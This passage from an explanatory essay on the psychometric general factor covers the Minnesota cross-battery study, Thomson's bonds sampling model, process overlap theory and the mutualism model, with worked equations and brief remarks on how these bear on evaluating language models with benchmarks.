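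These are correlations between factors, so test error can't explain why they fall short of 1. The achievement factor summarised only two group factors, one for reading and writing and one for mathematics, and in that respect it resembles the Cattell test. School learning also depends on teaching, motivation and persistence. Whatever the causes, squaring 0.83 gives 0.69, so about 31% of the variation in general school achievement was unrelated to general cognitive ability. Tests of school achievement are also fairly similar to intelligence tests. The researchers counted two tests from the Kaufman achievement battery, listening comprehension and oral expression, as cognitive tests because they fitted better with that group.

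### Did the test makers build in the agreement?

The statistician Samuel Wilks proved in 1938 that if researchers combine the *same* large set of positively correlated tests with two different sets of positive weights, the totals will correlate at nearly 1. Johnson and colleagues point out that this undermines earlier studies that compared methods of extracting *g* from a single battery. It doesn't undermine comparisons between different batteries, because positive correlations don't guarantee that different batteries will have nearly the same general factor. The cognitive and achievement tests correlate positively, as do the Cattell test and the seamen's other batteries, yet their general factors clearly differ.

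Item selection is a more serious worry. Test makers normally try out more items than they need and discard those that correlate poorly with the total score, so a finished test is more coherent than the questions its makers first thought of. If the total in question is the score on that same test, the harm is limited. Dropping odd items from a vocabulary test makes it a purer measure of vocabulary, but it can't make vocabulary correlate with block designs if the two are unrelated in the population. If makers instead keep the items that agree with an established IQ test, or drop whole tests that don't correlate with the rest of the battery, they do help to create the positive manifold that researchers later find. (Researchers who analysed the scores of 591 language models also removed items first.)

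To save time and avoid duplication, the Minnesota researchers left out eight tests from the original batteries, including tests of originality, drawing and social perception. They then dropped a test of aesthetic judgement because they considered it not directly relevant to cognitive ability. These are among the tests least like the ones that remained, and social perception belongs to the area that Spearman admitted in 1927 was poorly covered. Nobody knows whether including them would have lowered the correlation of 0.99, but leaving them out made the study a less demanding test of the principle.

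However, some of the evidence for the positive manifold comes from measures that no psychologist had filtered. The schoolmasters whose marks Spearman used in 1904 taught Classics and mathematics for reasons unrelated to whether ability in the two was correlated. Selection by test makers may therefore exaggerate the general factor but is unlikely to have produced it.

The batteries also share conventions. All three included vocabulary, and two asked people to repeat strings of digits, though Johnson and colleagues stress that none of their tasks directly overlapped and that the formats differed. Most of the tests in the first two batteries were designed to last between three and ten minutes. Almost everything in the study is a short, self-contained task that a stranger sets and scores. The close agreement between the batteries is good evidence about other tasks of that kind, but much weaker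 evidence about running a shop for a year or bringing up a child, where the work is long and there is no agreed way to score it.

John Horn, long the most persistent critic of the general factor, went further. According to Floyd and colleagues, he regarded *g* as a hodgepodge of distinct abilities that changes with the tests researchers analyse. John Carroll, who reanalysed more than 460 sets of test data, accepted a general factor but granted that the tests included "colored" or "flavored" it. The evidence favours Carroll. A speed test's loading rises among other speed tests, and a battery of matrix puzzles produces a factor that strongly reflects matrix puzzles. But the three broad batteries in Minnesota did not produce visibly different general factors, as they should have if Horn had been right, since their makers had emphasised different things.

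### One general factor or two?

A recent challenge starts from an odd pattern that also appears in the Minnesota data. Psychologists often treat Raven's matrices as the best single test of *g*, but a slightly modified version had a loading of only 0.67, while the three vocabulary tests reached 0.81 or 0.82. Group factors show the reverse order. The factor for fluid reasoning, which means solving unfamiliar problems, is often indistinguishable from *g*, unlike the factor for acquired knowledge.

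Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues (2026), in *More than "just 1 g"?*, call this the *g* paradox and propose two general factors. They argue that reasoning tests are reflective measures, meaning that their scores reflect a common cause, while knowledge tests contribute to a formative measure, an index made up of its parts, like a price index. If they are right, a battery of vocabulary and general knowledge tests and a battery of puzzles would rank people on two overlapping but different quantities, and the choice between them would matter more than Spearman thought.

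Sarraf and colleagues support the claim with data on 66 tests taken by 3,927 young people. The fluid group factor had a loading of 0.99 on *g* and the knowledge factor 0.81, but single knowledge tests had a higher average loading (0.71) than single reasoning tests (0.66). A model with one general factor can easily produce this pattern, although they consider it anomalous for such a model. A test's loading on *g* is its loading on the group factor multiplied by the group factor's loading on *g*. Knowledge tests resemble one another closely and have an average loading of about 0.88 on their group factor, which gives 0.88 × 0.81 = 0.71. Reasoning tests have less in common and average about 0.67, which gives 0.67 × 0.99 = 0.66. The reported loadings were calculated this way, from a model with a single *g*.

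Their other main argument is genetic. They used four large datasets to test whether a general genetic factor has a larger direct effect on knowledge tests than on reasoning tests, beyond its effect through ordinary *g*. The average difference was 0.04, only just statistically significant, and one of the four datasets showed no difference. Two of the researchers decided which tests counted as knowledge and which as reasoning. In the dataset they examined most closely, 14 of 20 direct effects were positive. They give the probability of this happening by chance as 0.037, but that is the probability of getting *exactly* 14. The probability of 14 or more is 0.058, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The proposal may turn out to be right, but so far it gives little reason to expect broad batteries to disagree.

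### Ranking, prediction and certification in people

For ranking, the human evidence supports a qualified version of Spearman's principle. Batteries that draw on several group factors have almost the same general factor, so a researcher who wants to compare large groups or study *g* itself can choose among them fairly freely. But the choice matters when a school is deciding about one child. For example, if a special programme admits children with an IQ of 130 or more, scores follow a bell curve, and two tests correlate at 0.76, only about 38% of the children who qualify on one test would also qualify on the other.

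Predicting performance on a new task from *g* is difficult because the loadings in Minnesota varied widely. Perfect knowledge of *g* would account for 72% of the variation in the family-tree test, which had the highest loading, but only 10% in a test of tracing a path through a grid of dots, which had the lowest. The average over all 42 tests was 38%. Johnson and colleagues found that numerical skill, word knowledge and memory span, among other things, connected tests in different batteries independently of *g*, so much of the remaining variation is not noise. As Ackerman argued, a test that resembles the new task would capture such skills. It would also help in estimating the task's loading.

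None of these studies shows whether a participant can do a particular task, such as filling in a tax return. The Minnesota participants' average IQ of 118.5, for example, was based on 1955 norms, so it compares them with Americans tested a generation earlier.

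## Thomson's sampling model: positive correlations without a single ability

The agreement between broad human test batteries doesn't explain why the tests correlate. Spearman's explanation was that every test draws on a single capacity, perhaps a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson, a professor of education at Newcastle and then Edinburgh, argued for more than thirty years that the same correlations would appear if people had no such capacity and the tests drew on overlapping sets of small mental components. Thomson himself developed dozens of ability tests for selecting pupils and distributed them in the millions (Deary, Brett and colleagues, 2025, *Intelligence, Education, and Society*). But his explanation changes what a tester has to check before trusting a small, varied test.

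### Correlations from dice

Thomson first made his case in 1916 with dice, using a method from the biologist Raphael Weldon. Suppose someone throws twelve dice and adds them up, then rethrows six of them and adds up all twelve again. Over many repetitions, the first and second totals will correlate at about 0.5, because they share half their dice. Thomson treated totals of this kind as imitation test scores. He let groups of tests share dice, but no die was common to all the tests. The correlations still formed the pattern that Spearman had taken as evidence of a general factor.

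An example with twelve dice and four imaginary tests shows how tests can correlate positively without a single shared ability. The four tests make six pairs, and each pair has two dice that count towards only those two tests. Every test score is the total of six dice. Any two tests share two of their six dice, so they correlate at 2/6, or 0.33. All the tetrad differences are zero, and a factor analysis finds a perfect general factor on which every test loads 0.58, even though no die affects more than two of the tests.

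This example works neatly because the overlaps are all equal. Thomson later showed that random overlaps produce much the same result when there are many components.

### The bonds model

In the mature version of the theory, the mind contains a large number, N, of components called bonds. Thomson never settled what a bond was. *An intelligent Scotland* (Deary, 2013) mentions that Thomson used phrases like "neural arcs", but he also allowed that some bonds might come from education. People differ in the strength of each bond, and the strength of one bond is independent of the strength of another. A test uses each bond with a certain probability, *p*, which Thomson called the test's richness. The score is the sum of the strengths of the bonds used.

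To derive the correlation between two tests, let the strength of each bond have a variance of 1. Test 1 uses about p₁N bonds, so its scores have a variance of p₁N, and test 2's have a variance of p₂N. The two tests draw their bonds independently, so the chance that both use a given bond is p₁p₂, and they share about p₁p₂N bonds. Only the shared bonds make the scores vary together, so their covariance is also p₁p₂N. Dividing this by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

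r₁₂ = p₁p₂N / √(p₁N × p₂N) = √(p₁p₂)

The expected correlation between two tests doesn't depend on the size of the pool. If one test uses 64% of the bonds and another uses 25%, they should correlate at √(0.64 × 0.25) = 0.40, whether the mind has a thousand bonds or a billion.

Spearman's tetrad check can't tell this model from his own. For any four tests,

r₁₂r₃₄ − r₁₃r₂₄ = √(p₁p₂p₃p₄) − √(p₁p₃p₂p₄) = 0

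The total strength of all the bonds takes the place of *g*. A test that uses a share p of the bonds correlates with that total at √p, and this correlation is its loading. In Spearman's school data, Classics had a loading of 0.96 and music 0.65, so Classics would use 92% of the boys' bonds and music 42%.

These are expected values, and actual draws overlap more or less than expected. If two tests each use 200 bonds from a pool of 1,000, their correlation will typically be within about 0.03 of the expected 0.20. If they each use 4 bonds from a pool of 20, the typical deviation is 0.18, and the pattern disappears. *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) reports that Thomson took such details seriously enough to calculate by hand all 1,078,110 correlations that followed from a model of the mind with only twelve bonds.

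### When a varied test works and when it fails

Suppose each test draws on a random 20% of a single pool. Two such tests correlate at only 0.20, but the composite score on ten of them correlates at 0.85 with the strength of the whole pool, and the composite scores on two such ten-test batteries correlate at 0.71. Both composite correlations are higher for longer batteries. The indifference of the indicator therefore still holds in this model, although no single ability produces the correlations.

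The model also explains how a small test could be adequate for an unlimited task space. If each task draws a random 20% of the bonds, ten tasks reach about 89% of them, since the chance that all ten miss a given bond is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. Nobody could try every task, because a pool of just 1,000 bonds contains more different sets of 200 than the observable universe contains atoms. But the tester only needs to cover the bonds, and a few varied tests can do that while leaving almost every task untried.

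This depends on the tests drawing from the whole pool. Suppose instead that every test in the battery uses the same number of bonds as before but draws them from only one half of the pool. The table compares ten-test batteries of the two kinds.

| | Tests draw on the whole pool | Tests draw on one half |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two tests in the battery | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Correlation between two such batteries | 0.71 | 0.87 |
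| Correlation of the battery with the whole pool | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| The same, for an endless battery | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Correlation of the ten-test battery with a new task that uses 20% of the bonds, all from the other half | 0.38 | 0 |

The half-pool battery is the worse measure of the whole pool, and it provides no information about tasks that use only the other half. But, like a battery from a single domain in Spearman's model, it would look better to a tester who had only the scores. Its tetrad differences vanish, as they would if the tests shared a single general ability, so the tester couldn't tell from the scores that half the pool was missing. If a battery's tests reach a share *s* of the pool's bonds, its correlation with the whole pool can't exceed √s. The limit is 0.95 for a battery that reaches 90% of the bonds and 0.50 for one that reaches a quarter.

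Mulaik and McDonald proved that a battery of tests doesn't determine the larger domain it belongs to. In Thomson's model, this means the same ten tests could be a fair sample of a small pool of bonds or a lopsided sample of a large one. The only way to find out which is to try tasks of a different kind. Psychologists have done this with people for a century, and Jensen reported finding no two mental abilities that were consistently uncorrelated. Existing human tests therefore don't seem to divide into groups that use separate pools, but there could still be bonds that none of them use.

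Performance on a single task is as hard to predict as in Spearman's model. Even a perfect measure of the pool's total strength would correlate at only 0.45 with performance on the next random task. To predict it better, a tester would have to know which bonds the task uses.

### Is it general ability in pieces?

Spearman thought Thomson had misunderstood him. He replied in a short note in 1916, in a survey of factor theories in 1920 and in two pages of *The Abilities of Man*. In an exasperated 1927 rejoinder, which Tredoux quotes, he begged Thomson to consider whether he had understood the theory he kept attacking.

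One of Spearman's objections was that the bonds model left no room for differences between individuals. If a person has each of 10,000 bonds with a probability of one half, about 95% of people will have between 4,900 and 5,100 of them, so everyone will be nearly equal. The correlations would look the same, because they don't depend on how large the differences between people are. Thomson answered that people might differ in the average level of their bonds, or in their quality. That would allow for individual differences, but if one person's bonds are consistently better than another's, the bonds are no longer independent, and their average quality is a general factor of the kind Thomson wanted to do without.

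Tredoux goes further and argues that the model is Spearman's theory in different vocabulary. Any bond can contribute to any test, so each bond is already a small piece of general ability, and a test's richness is the same thing as its loading. Thomson claimed that the laws of chance alone made tetrad differences vanish, but the result also requires assuming a stock of all-purpose bonds, and chance drops out of the formula once expected values are taken. On this view, Thomson assumed general ability "piecewise" rather than explaining it.

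Tredoux also doubts that the model could describe a working mind. Hard problems usually have steps that depend on one another, so something has to divide up the work, keep the bonds from all working on the same part, and combine the results. Independent bonds that only add their contributions do none of this. Thomson could reply that he never meant the addition literally. He wrote that the combined action of several bonds need not be "the mere sum of their separate actions", and he left others to describe the mechanism.

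Tredoux is right that when tests draw at random from a single pool of bonds, the pool's total strength behaves exactly like *g*, and a tester who wants to rank people needn't care whether it has parts. But this holds only if every test can draw on every bond. Thomson's 1916 dice did not meet that condition, since no die counted towards all the tests, and neither does a battery confined to half the pool. In such cases a general factor fits the scores well, but a tester can infer little from it about tasks outside the battery. Thomson's model is therefore most useful to a tester as a warning about how the tests were chosen, which Spearman's equation doesn't provide.

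Historians disagree about how firmly Thomson believed in the bonds theory. Deary and colleagues found no mention of it by name in the archive of his public lectures, and they conclude that he regarded it as one possibility among others. He came close to it in Cambridge in 1930, when he said that random samples of anything extremely complex show the relationships on which Spearman relied, so that "complexity apes simplicity". Tredoux quotes much bolder claims from Thomson's books. In the 1950 edition of his textbook, Thomson suggested that the quarrel would end if psychologists treated factors as statistical coefficients, perhaps no more real than an index of the cost of living. He dropped the passage from the next edition, a year later.

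### Evidence beyond the correlations

Because the two models predict the same correlations, critics of the bonds model have looked for other evidence. Eysenck (1987), in *Thomson's "Bonds" or Spearman's "Energy"*, reasoned that if a test's loading depends on how many bonds it uses, simple tests should have low loadings. He cited Robert Thorndike's analysis of aircrew selection tests. Thorndike had inserted a test of discrimination reaction time, which measures how fast people respond correctly to different signals, into six different sets of eight tests. Its loadings ranged from 0.52 to 0.61 and averaged 0.58, higher than those of reading comprehension, arithmetic reasoning or general information. On Thomson's model, such a test would use about a third of all the bonds in the mind, more than arithmetic does. Eysenck found this so implausible that he called the theory disproved.

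Eysenck's argument assumes that one can tell how many bonds a test uses by looking at it, which nobody can do while bonds remain undefined. The loading may also depend partly on the other tests, since all six sets came from research on aircrew selection and a general factor is weighted towards whatever its battery emphasises. Eysenck also reports a finding that is consistent with Thomson's model. Across eight reaction-time tests, the average response time on a test correlated 0.95 with the strength of its relation to IQ. The bonds model predicts this if slower tests are more complex, although a set of simpler choice tasks did not show the pattern.

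van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, summarise two further objections from Jensen and Eysenck. Some tests that seem unrelated, such as searching a visual display and searching one's memory, can correlate highly, while repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards often correlate only modestly. And if bonds are scattered at random over all tasks, brain damage should weaken everything a little, whereas it sometimes destroys one skill and spares the rest. Van der Maas's team is not sure that the empirical claims behind these objections are robust. The brain-damage objection seems the most serious, because it concerns random sampling itself and doesn't require anyone to judge which tests have bonds in common.

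Jensen also complained that the theory was too vague to be directly falsifiable. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that data have refuted it, and the vagueness helped the theory survive. Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009), in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*, formalized the theory mathematically and argued that it could compete with Spearman's. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013), in *Measuring mental capacity*, showed how to fit Thomson's model to test scores and estimate a person's mental capacity from them. They describe Thomson's and Spearman's models as statistically indistinguishable but radically different as accounts of the brain. In his lecture, Deary called them the "anarchic" and "monarchic" theories of intelligence, respectively, and said that neither modern statistics nor neuroscience could be used to choose between them.

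An online notebook, *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model*, suggests one possible way to distinguish Thomson's model from a factor model, though only as a question. When there are fewer factors than tests, a factor model allows only certain combinations of expected scores. With a single factor, the expected scores lie along a straight line. Thomson's model seems to allow any combination if a person has more separate abilities than there are tests. But real scores contain noise, which scatters them off the line under either model.

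### Process overlap theory

The model's main practical weakness has been that it doesn't define a bond, so a tester can't check whether a battery reaches the bonds. In 2016 the psychologists Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory, a version that specifies some of them. In this theory, a test draws on mental processes suited to its content rather than on a random sample. Spatial tests use spatial processes and verbal tests use verbal ones, but tests of nearly every kind also use some of the executive processes, which keep attention on the goal and shut out distractions. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, stress that no single process is necessary for every item on every test. As with the twelve dice, a general factor can appear as long as the overlaps are widespread.

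The theory also departs from Thomson in how the processes combine. He added them up, so strength in one bond could make up for weakness in any other. Kovacs and Conway allow this only within a domain, such as the spatial or the executive. To solve an item, a person has to meet the demands of each domain separately, so the chances multiply:

P(correct) = P₁ × P₂ × … × P_D

Each factor is the chance of meeting one domain's demands, and it rises with the person's total strength in the relevant processes, according to the formula

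P = e^S / (1 + e^S), where S = Σ a(θ − b)

In this formula, θ is the person's level on one process, *b* is the item's difficulty, *a* is how sharply the item separates stronger from weaker people, and the sum runs over the processes that the item uses in that domain. If someone has a 0.9 chance of meeting an item's executive demands and a 0.8 chance of meeting its spatial demands, her probability of solving it is 0.72. If her chance of meeting the executive demands falls to 0.5, her probability of solving the item cannot exceed 0.5, however strong her spatial skill is.

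Executive processes therefore act as a bottleneck. People who are weak in them do badly on tests of every kind, which makes those tests correlate. Among people who are strong in them, the bottleneck hardly matters, and scores depend mostly on verbal, spatial and other specific processes. This would explain the common finding that tests correlate less strongly among people of high ability than among people of low ability, which Thomson's model does not explain. It also limits the indifference of the indicator, because two varied batteries should rank the strongest candidates less consistently than the rest.

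Group factors also follow from the theory, because tests of the same kind share domain-specific processes as well as executive ones. Conway and colleagues list the lack of group factors as one failing of the older sampling models. Domain-specific processes may also help answer the objection from brain damage, because damage to the processes of one domain need not affect tests that don't use them.

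Kovacs and Conway conclude that *g* results from the correlations between abilities rather than causing them. IQ is then a formative index, like socioeconomic status. On this view, a high IQ doesn't cause someone to solve puzzles, just as a high socioeconomic status doesn't cause someone to earn a high salary. The index isn't arbitrary, since broad batteries such as those in Minnesota yield nearly identical general factors. But because it summarises several abilities, Kovacs and Conway recommend a large and diverse battery that also reports the person's strengths and weaknesses, which a single number would hide, especially in people of high ability.

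The evidence for the theory is still thin. Troche, von Gugelberg and colleagues (2021), in *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g*, tested it with data from 228 young adults. The participants took 18 short intelligence tests, which were combined into scores for reasoning, speed and memory. They also did computer tasks that measured sustained attention, selective attention and the speed of simple decisions. If different executive processes produce different parts of the positive manifold, each kind of attention should explain a part that the other doesn't. Instead, both kinds of attention and decision speed explained the same common part of the correlations. A single underlying ability could produce that result just as well. Troche and colleagues note that other executive processes might still behave as the theory predicts.

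This will be hard to test until the theory specifies which processes to measure. Conway and colleagues acknowledge that the original version treated the executive system as a black box, and that attention researchers disagree about how many executive processes there are and how to measure them. The theory has replaced Thomson's undefined bonds with processes that psychologists can at least try to measure, but it doesn't yet list those processes, so a tester can't use it to check a battery's coverage.

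### Do new tasks draw on the same pool?

Tredoux connects the old dispute with machines. He suggests that, with the right means, one can convert problems that look different into the same problem. He says we observe this in machine intelligence, which represents its material as positions in a mathematical space (embeddings) and translates between these spaces. He thinks this explains Spearman's indifference of the indicator. His remark is brief and offers no data, and he adds that such conversion is a matter of degree, depending on the problems and the resources available for solving them.

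In Thomson's terms, complete conversion would mean that all of a language model's tasks draw on a single pool. A varied set of benchmarks would then measure the whole pool, and evaluators wouldn't need to test most tasks. If conversion works well among mathematics, programming and examination questions but poorly between these and, say, managing a long negotiation, the benchmarks could all draw on one part of a larger pool. Existing benchmarks could correlate highly in either case, so an evaluator would have to give the same models tasks chosen to be unlike the benchmarks and see whether the models that lead on the benchmarks also lead on the new tasks.

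## The mutualism model: abilities that help each other grow

Thomson explained the correlations between tests by supposing that the tests draw on the same components. Mutualism, a more recent theory, explains them without a general ability or shared components. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues proposed that a person's abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because each one helps the others develop. For example, a good short-term memory helps a child learn better strategies, which help her use her memory more efficiently.

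Van der Maas and colleagues took ecologists' equations for species that benefit each other and applied them to mental abilities. Suppose lakes with clear water also tend to have more fish and a greater variety of plants. A factor analysis would produce a general factor of lake quality, but ecologists wouldn't need to look for a single cause behind it, because they know that the parts of a lake affect one another. If Van der Maas and colleagues are right, the general factor in mental abilities is a by-product of a particular set of abilities developing together, and a tester has less reason to expect it in abilities that developed separately.

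### The growth equation

In the model, ability *i* grows at the speed

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the current level of ability *i*, and aᵢ sets how fast it grows. Kᵢ is its limit without help from other abilities, which van der Maas and colleagues attribute mainly to biological constraints. Mᵢⱼ is how much ability *j* helps ability *i*, and the sum runs over all the abilities except *i* itself. In the model, people differ in their starting levels, growth rates and limits, but M is the same for everyone.

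The first term describes growth without help. While the ability is far below its limit, the bracket is close to 1 and growth speeds up. As the ability approaches its limit, the bracket shrinks to 0 and growth stops. The second term adds help from other abilities, which is greater when those abilities are more advanced.

An ability stops changing when the right-hand side is zero. Dividing by aᵢxᵢ/Kᵢ leaves Kᵢ − xᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ = 0, so

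xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

The final level of each ability is its own limit plus a weighted sum of the other abilities. Growth rates and starting levels affect how quickly a person reaches her final level, but not what it is. This fits Nancy Bayley's 1949 finding that test scores in the first three years of life had essentially no correlation with scores at 18.

### Ten abilities with unrelated limits

Suppose there are ten abilities, and each helps each of the others by the same amount, *m*. Every person's ten limits vary independently, so someone with a high limit for vocabulary is no more likely than anyone else to have a high limit for arithmetic. Write T for the sum of her ten limits. Adding up the ten equations shows that her abilities total T/(1 − 9m), and substituting this back gives

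xᵢ = (Kᵢ + cT) / (1 + m), where c = m / (1 − 9m)

Every ability now depends on T, and T contains all ten limits. If each limit has a variance of 1, the correlation between any two abilities is

r = (2c + 10c²) / (1 + 2c + 10c²)

The correlation between any two abilities is 0.21 when *m* is 0.05 and 0.58 when *m* is 0.08. In the stronger network, a person whose limits are all 10 ends up at 35.7 on every ability. If her limit for vocabulary were 14 instead, her vocabulary would reach 40.5 and each of the other nine abilities would reach 36.8.

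This example has no common cause, since the ten limits are unrelated and the amount of help is the same for everyone. But the 45 correlations are all equal, so every tetrad difference is zero and a one-factor model fits perfectly. Each ability has a loading of 0.76 in the stronger network and 0.46 in the weaker one.

Van der Maas and colleagues showed the same thing by simulating sixteen abilities in 1,000 imaginary people. In the first simulation, the limits were unrelated and the abilities didn't help one another, and the correlations were close to zero. In the second, the abilities still didn't help one another, but the limits correlated at 0.5, as they would if they all depended on one general resource. In the third, the limits were unrelated, but each ability helped every other by 0.05. The second and third simulations both produced correlations of about 0.5 and a single factor, and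 nobody could have told from the scores which simulation had produced them.

In this model, the sum of a person's limits acts as *g* because it determines her total score. Since it is only a sum, people can score highly for different reasons. One person may have exceptionally high limits in memory, another in language, and a third may simply have no low limits. Researchers who looked for a biological basis for their shared advantage would not find one.

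The amount of help, *m*, has to stay small. With ten abilities, it must be below 1/9 (about 0.11), because otherwise the abilities make one another grow without limit.

### Uneven networks

Real abilities presumably don't all help one another equally. When van der Maas and colleagues drew the amounts of help at random, with an average of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.03, a few were negative, meaning that one ability held another back. The results were much the same, except that the correlations varied more. With a standard deviation of 0.06, about a fifth of the amounts were negative. The positive manifold remained, but it took more factors to fit the data.

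The model can also produce group factors. In another simulation, the sixteen abilities formed four groups of four, with an *m* of 0.08 within groups and 0.02 between them. The equilibrium equation implies correlations of about 0.25 between abilities in the same group and 0.13 between abilities in different groups. Four factors were needed to fit the simulated data. These factors correlated with one another, and a model with a general factor above them fitted well. Psychologists find the same hierarchy in real test scores.

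Other networks don't resemble a factor model. In one such network, ten abilities are arranged in a circle and each helps only its two neighbours, by 0.30. Every correlation is still positive, but neighbours correlate at 0.60 and abilities on opposite sides of the circle at only 0.04. The table shows the results of splitting the ten abilities into two batteries of five, either by assigning alternate abilities to each battery or by cutting the circle in half.

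| | Correlation between two abilities | Batteries of alternate abilities | Batteries from opposite halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each ability helps all the others (0.08) | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Each ability helps its two neighbours (0.30) | 0.04 to 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.31 |

In the first network, any choice of five abilities is as good as any other. In the circle, batteries that are spread out agree just as well, but batteries confined to one half barely agree. The choice of tests can therefore matter even when there is a positive manifold. Varying the tests guards against a poor choice under mutualism, as it does under Spearman's model with group factors.

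### Thermometers and price indexes

A reflective measure is an effect of what it measures. In 2017, van der Maas and colleagues gave the example of mediocre thermometers read in many different places. A factor analysis of the readings would find a single factor, the temperature. Temperature exists whether or not anyone owns a thermometer, and it causes the readings. A formative measure, by contrast, is a summary of its parts. A share index goes up because companies' share prices go up, and no separate quantity makes them all rise.

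In Spearman's theory, test scores are reflective measures of *g*, meaning that *g* causes them. Under mutualism, as in Kovacs and Conway's (2019) process overlap theory, *g* is an index that summarizes the scores.

Defenders of mutualism treat *g* as an index of abilities rather than their cause, which seems to contradict the indifference of the indicator. If *g* were a cause, replacing one memory test with another that has a different loading would change how precise the measurement is, but the tester would still be measuring the same thing. The parts of an index are interchangeable only if they are completely equivalent, because different parts make a different index. No single set of weights is correct, so the tester has to choose on practical grounds, such as how well the index predicts success at school or work. A society that comes to value computational thinking might add a test of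 it. If the environment is also part of the mutual help, the number of books someone owns could count towards the index. On this view, Edwin Boring's 1923 definition of intelligence as whatever the tests test, which psychology students learn to dismiss, would be roughly right.

The conclusion holds for what a score means, but different batteries can still agree. The network with equal help of 0.08 has the same correlations as a one-factor model with loadings of 0.76, so two five-test batteries correlate at 0.87 in both. In both, a battery also correlates at 0.71 with performance on a sixth ability. Two price indexes with different goods in them can likewise agree for years, as long as the prices move together. A tester who only wants to rank people on abilities from such a network can therefore follow Spearman's principle without believing in *g*.

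Suppose an eleventh ability lies outside the network. It neither helps the other ten nor receives help from them, and its limit is unrelated to theirs. It will have zero correlation with any battery drawn from the ten, even one that includes them all. If *g* were a cause of performance on every mental task, as Spearman thought, it would also affect the eleventh ability, and a good measure of *g* would carry some information about it. Under mutualism, a tester would need evidence that the new ability had interacted with the others as it developed before using their scores to draw conclusions about it.

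This difference may have little practical effect for people. Human abilities correlate so widely that, if mutualism is true, the network seems to connect most of the abilities psychologists have tested. The difference matters more in a population whose abilities developed in some other way, because we couldn't rely on the correlations found in people.

### Gignac's objections

If the positive manifold emerges during development, it ought to be weaker in young children. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (Gignac, 2014) tested this with data from 5,200 people aged two and a half to 90. Gignac measured the strength of the general factor by omega hierarchical, the share of variation in the total score that comes from *g*. This share rose only slightly between the ages of two and a half and about ten, and much or all of the rise seemed to come from differences in the number of tests each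 age group took. He concluded that the data did not confirm mutualism, but noted important limitations of the study.

A general factor that is already strong at two and a half can be compatible with the mutualism model. In the 2006 simulations, the strength of the general factor depended on how much the abilities helped one another (*m*). With an *m* of 0.05, it rose for much of development and then fell a little. With 0.065, it rose very early and then stayed level, finishing its rise before the average level of ability had visibly started to increase. In that second case, the rise would have to happen in infancy. Van der Maas and colleagues cite a study of babies aged seven and twelve months in which the tests correlated much less than they do in older children. They also accepted in advance that a strong general factor in infancy would be a problem for their model. However, because the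 model fits both a slow rise and a quick one, it makes a weak prediction about school-age children.

In his second objection, from 2016, Gignac argued that many separate helping relationships were very unlikely to produce group factors whose correlations a single general factor could explain. He therefore expected mutualism to leave some positive correlations unexplained, but in several datasets he found none. In *Comment on “Residual group-level factor associations”* (2016), Van der Maas and Kan used simulations to show that his main premise was wrong.

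The premise fails in the example with four groups of abilities. Each pair of groups has the same correlation, so one general factor explains all the correlations. The circle would leave a great deal unexplained. Gignac's data therefore count against very uneven networks, but not against mutualism in general. How uneven a network can be before the unexplained correlations become visible depends on how much the abilities help each other, which nobody has measured.

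The same exchange included the claim that *g* theory is simpler. Ten abilities have 90 possible helping relationships, compared with ten loadings in a one-factor model, and a theory with 90 free numbers could fit almost anything. Van der Maas and colleagues had already answered in 2006 that researchers can restrict the numbers, for instance by making them all equal or setting many to zero, and that *g* is a rather mysterious quantity to assume. Restricting the numbers answers the objection only if researchers choose the restrictions before they see the scores.

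### Fitting networks to test scores

Since then, researchers have tried to compare the theories by fitting both kinds of model to the same data. A network model has no factors and directly links two tests if they still correlate once the other tests are held constant. In their 2017 review, van der Maas and colleagues compared three models of scores on the third edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale. A network with only the statistically significant links fitted better than either a model with correlated group factors or one with *g* above the group factors.

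A network has an advantage here if the researcher uses the data to decide which links to keep. In *Extending psychometric network analysis*, Kan, van der Maas and Levine (2019) put network models in the same statistical framework as factor models, so that both could be judged by the same measures of fit, and tried the method on three independent datasets. They also ran simulations, which suggested that the networks were unlikely to have done well only because they had too many free parameters. They concluded that the results agreed better with mutualism than with mainstream *g* theory, although they did not rule out common influences such as genes.

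Comparing factor models with network models is technically difficult. Kan, De Jonge and colleagues warned in *How to compare psychometric factor and network models* (2020) that the standard software for factor models is not suitable for this comparison. A good fit also provides little evidence about causes. Scores generated by a single factor can be represented as a network that links every test to every other, and scores generated by mutual help can fit a factor model perfectly. A link between vocabulary and arithmetic might mean that one helps the other grow, that both tests use the same process, or that the same teacher taught both.

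Pure mutualism may not be the whole explanation. Tests with high loadings on *g* also tend to be more heritable. To reproduce this pattern in 2006, van der Maas and colleagues had to let the genetic parts of different limits correlate, at between 0.01 and 0.09. These correlations are tiny, but they are a common influence of the kind the model was meant to do without. By 2017 the team favoured a model that combined mutual help during growth, tests that draw on several abilities at once, and a few central abilities, such as working memory, that affect many others.

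### Raising one ability

Mutualism and a pure *g* model predict different results when someone improves a single ability. In Spearman's equation, practice at mental arithmetic raises only the specific part of the arithmetic score, not *g*, so the other scores don't change. Under mutualism, the other abilities improve too. In the ten-ability network with an *m* of 0.08, each of the other nine rises by about 22% of the gain in the trained one. If arithmetic goes up by 4.5 points, vocabulary goes up by 1, and the total across all ten abilities rises by three times the arithmetic gain.

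Training has a lasting effect only if it raises an ability's limit or continues indefinitely. Final levels don't depend on starting levels, so after a short course that raises arithmetic without changing its limit, all the abilities drift back to where they were.

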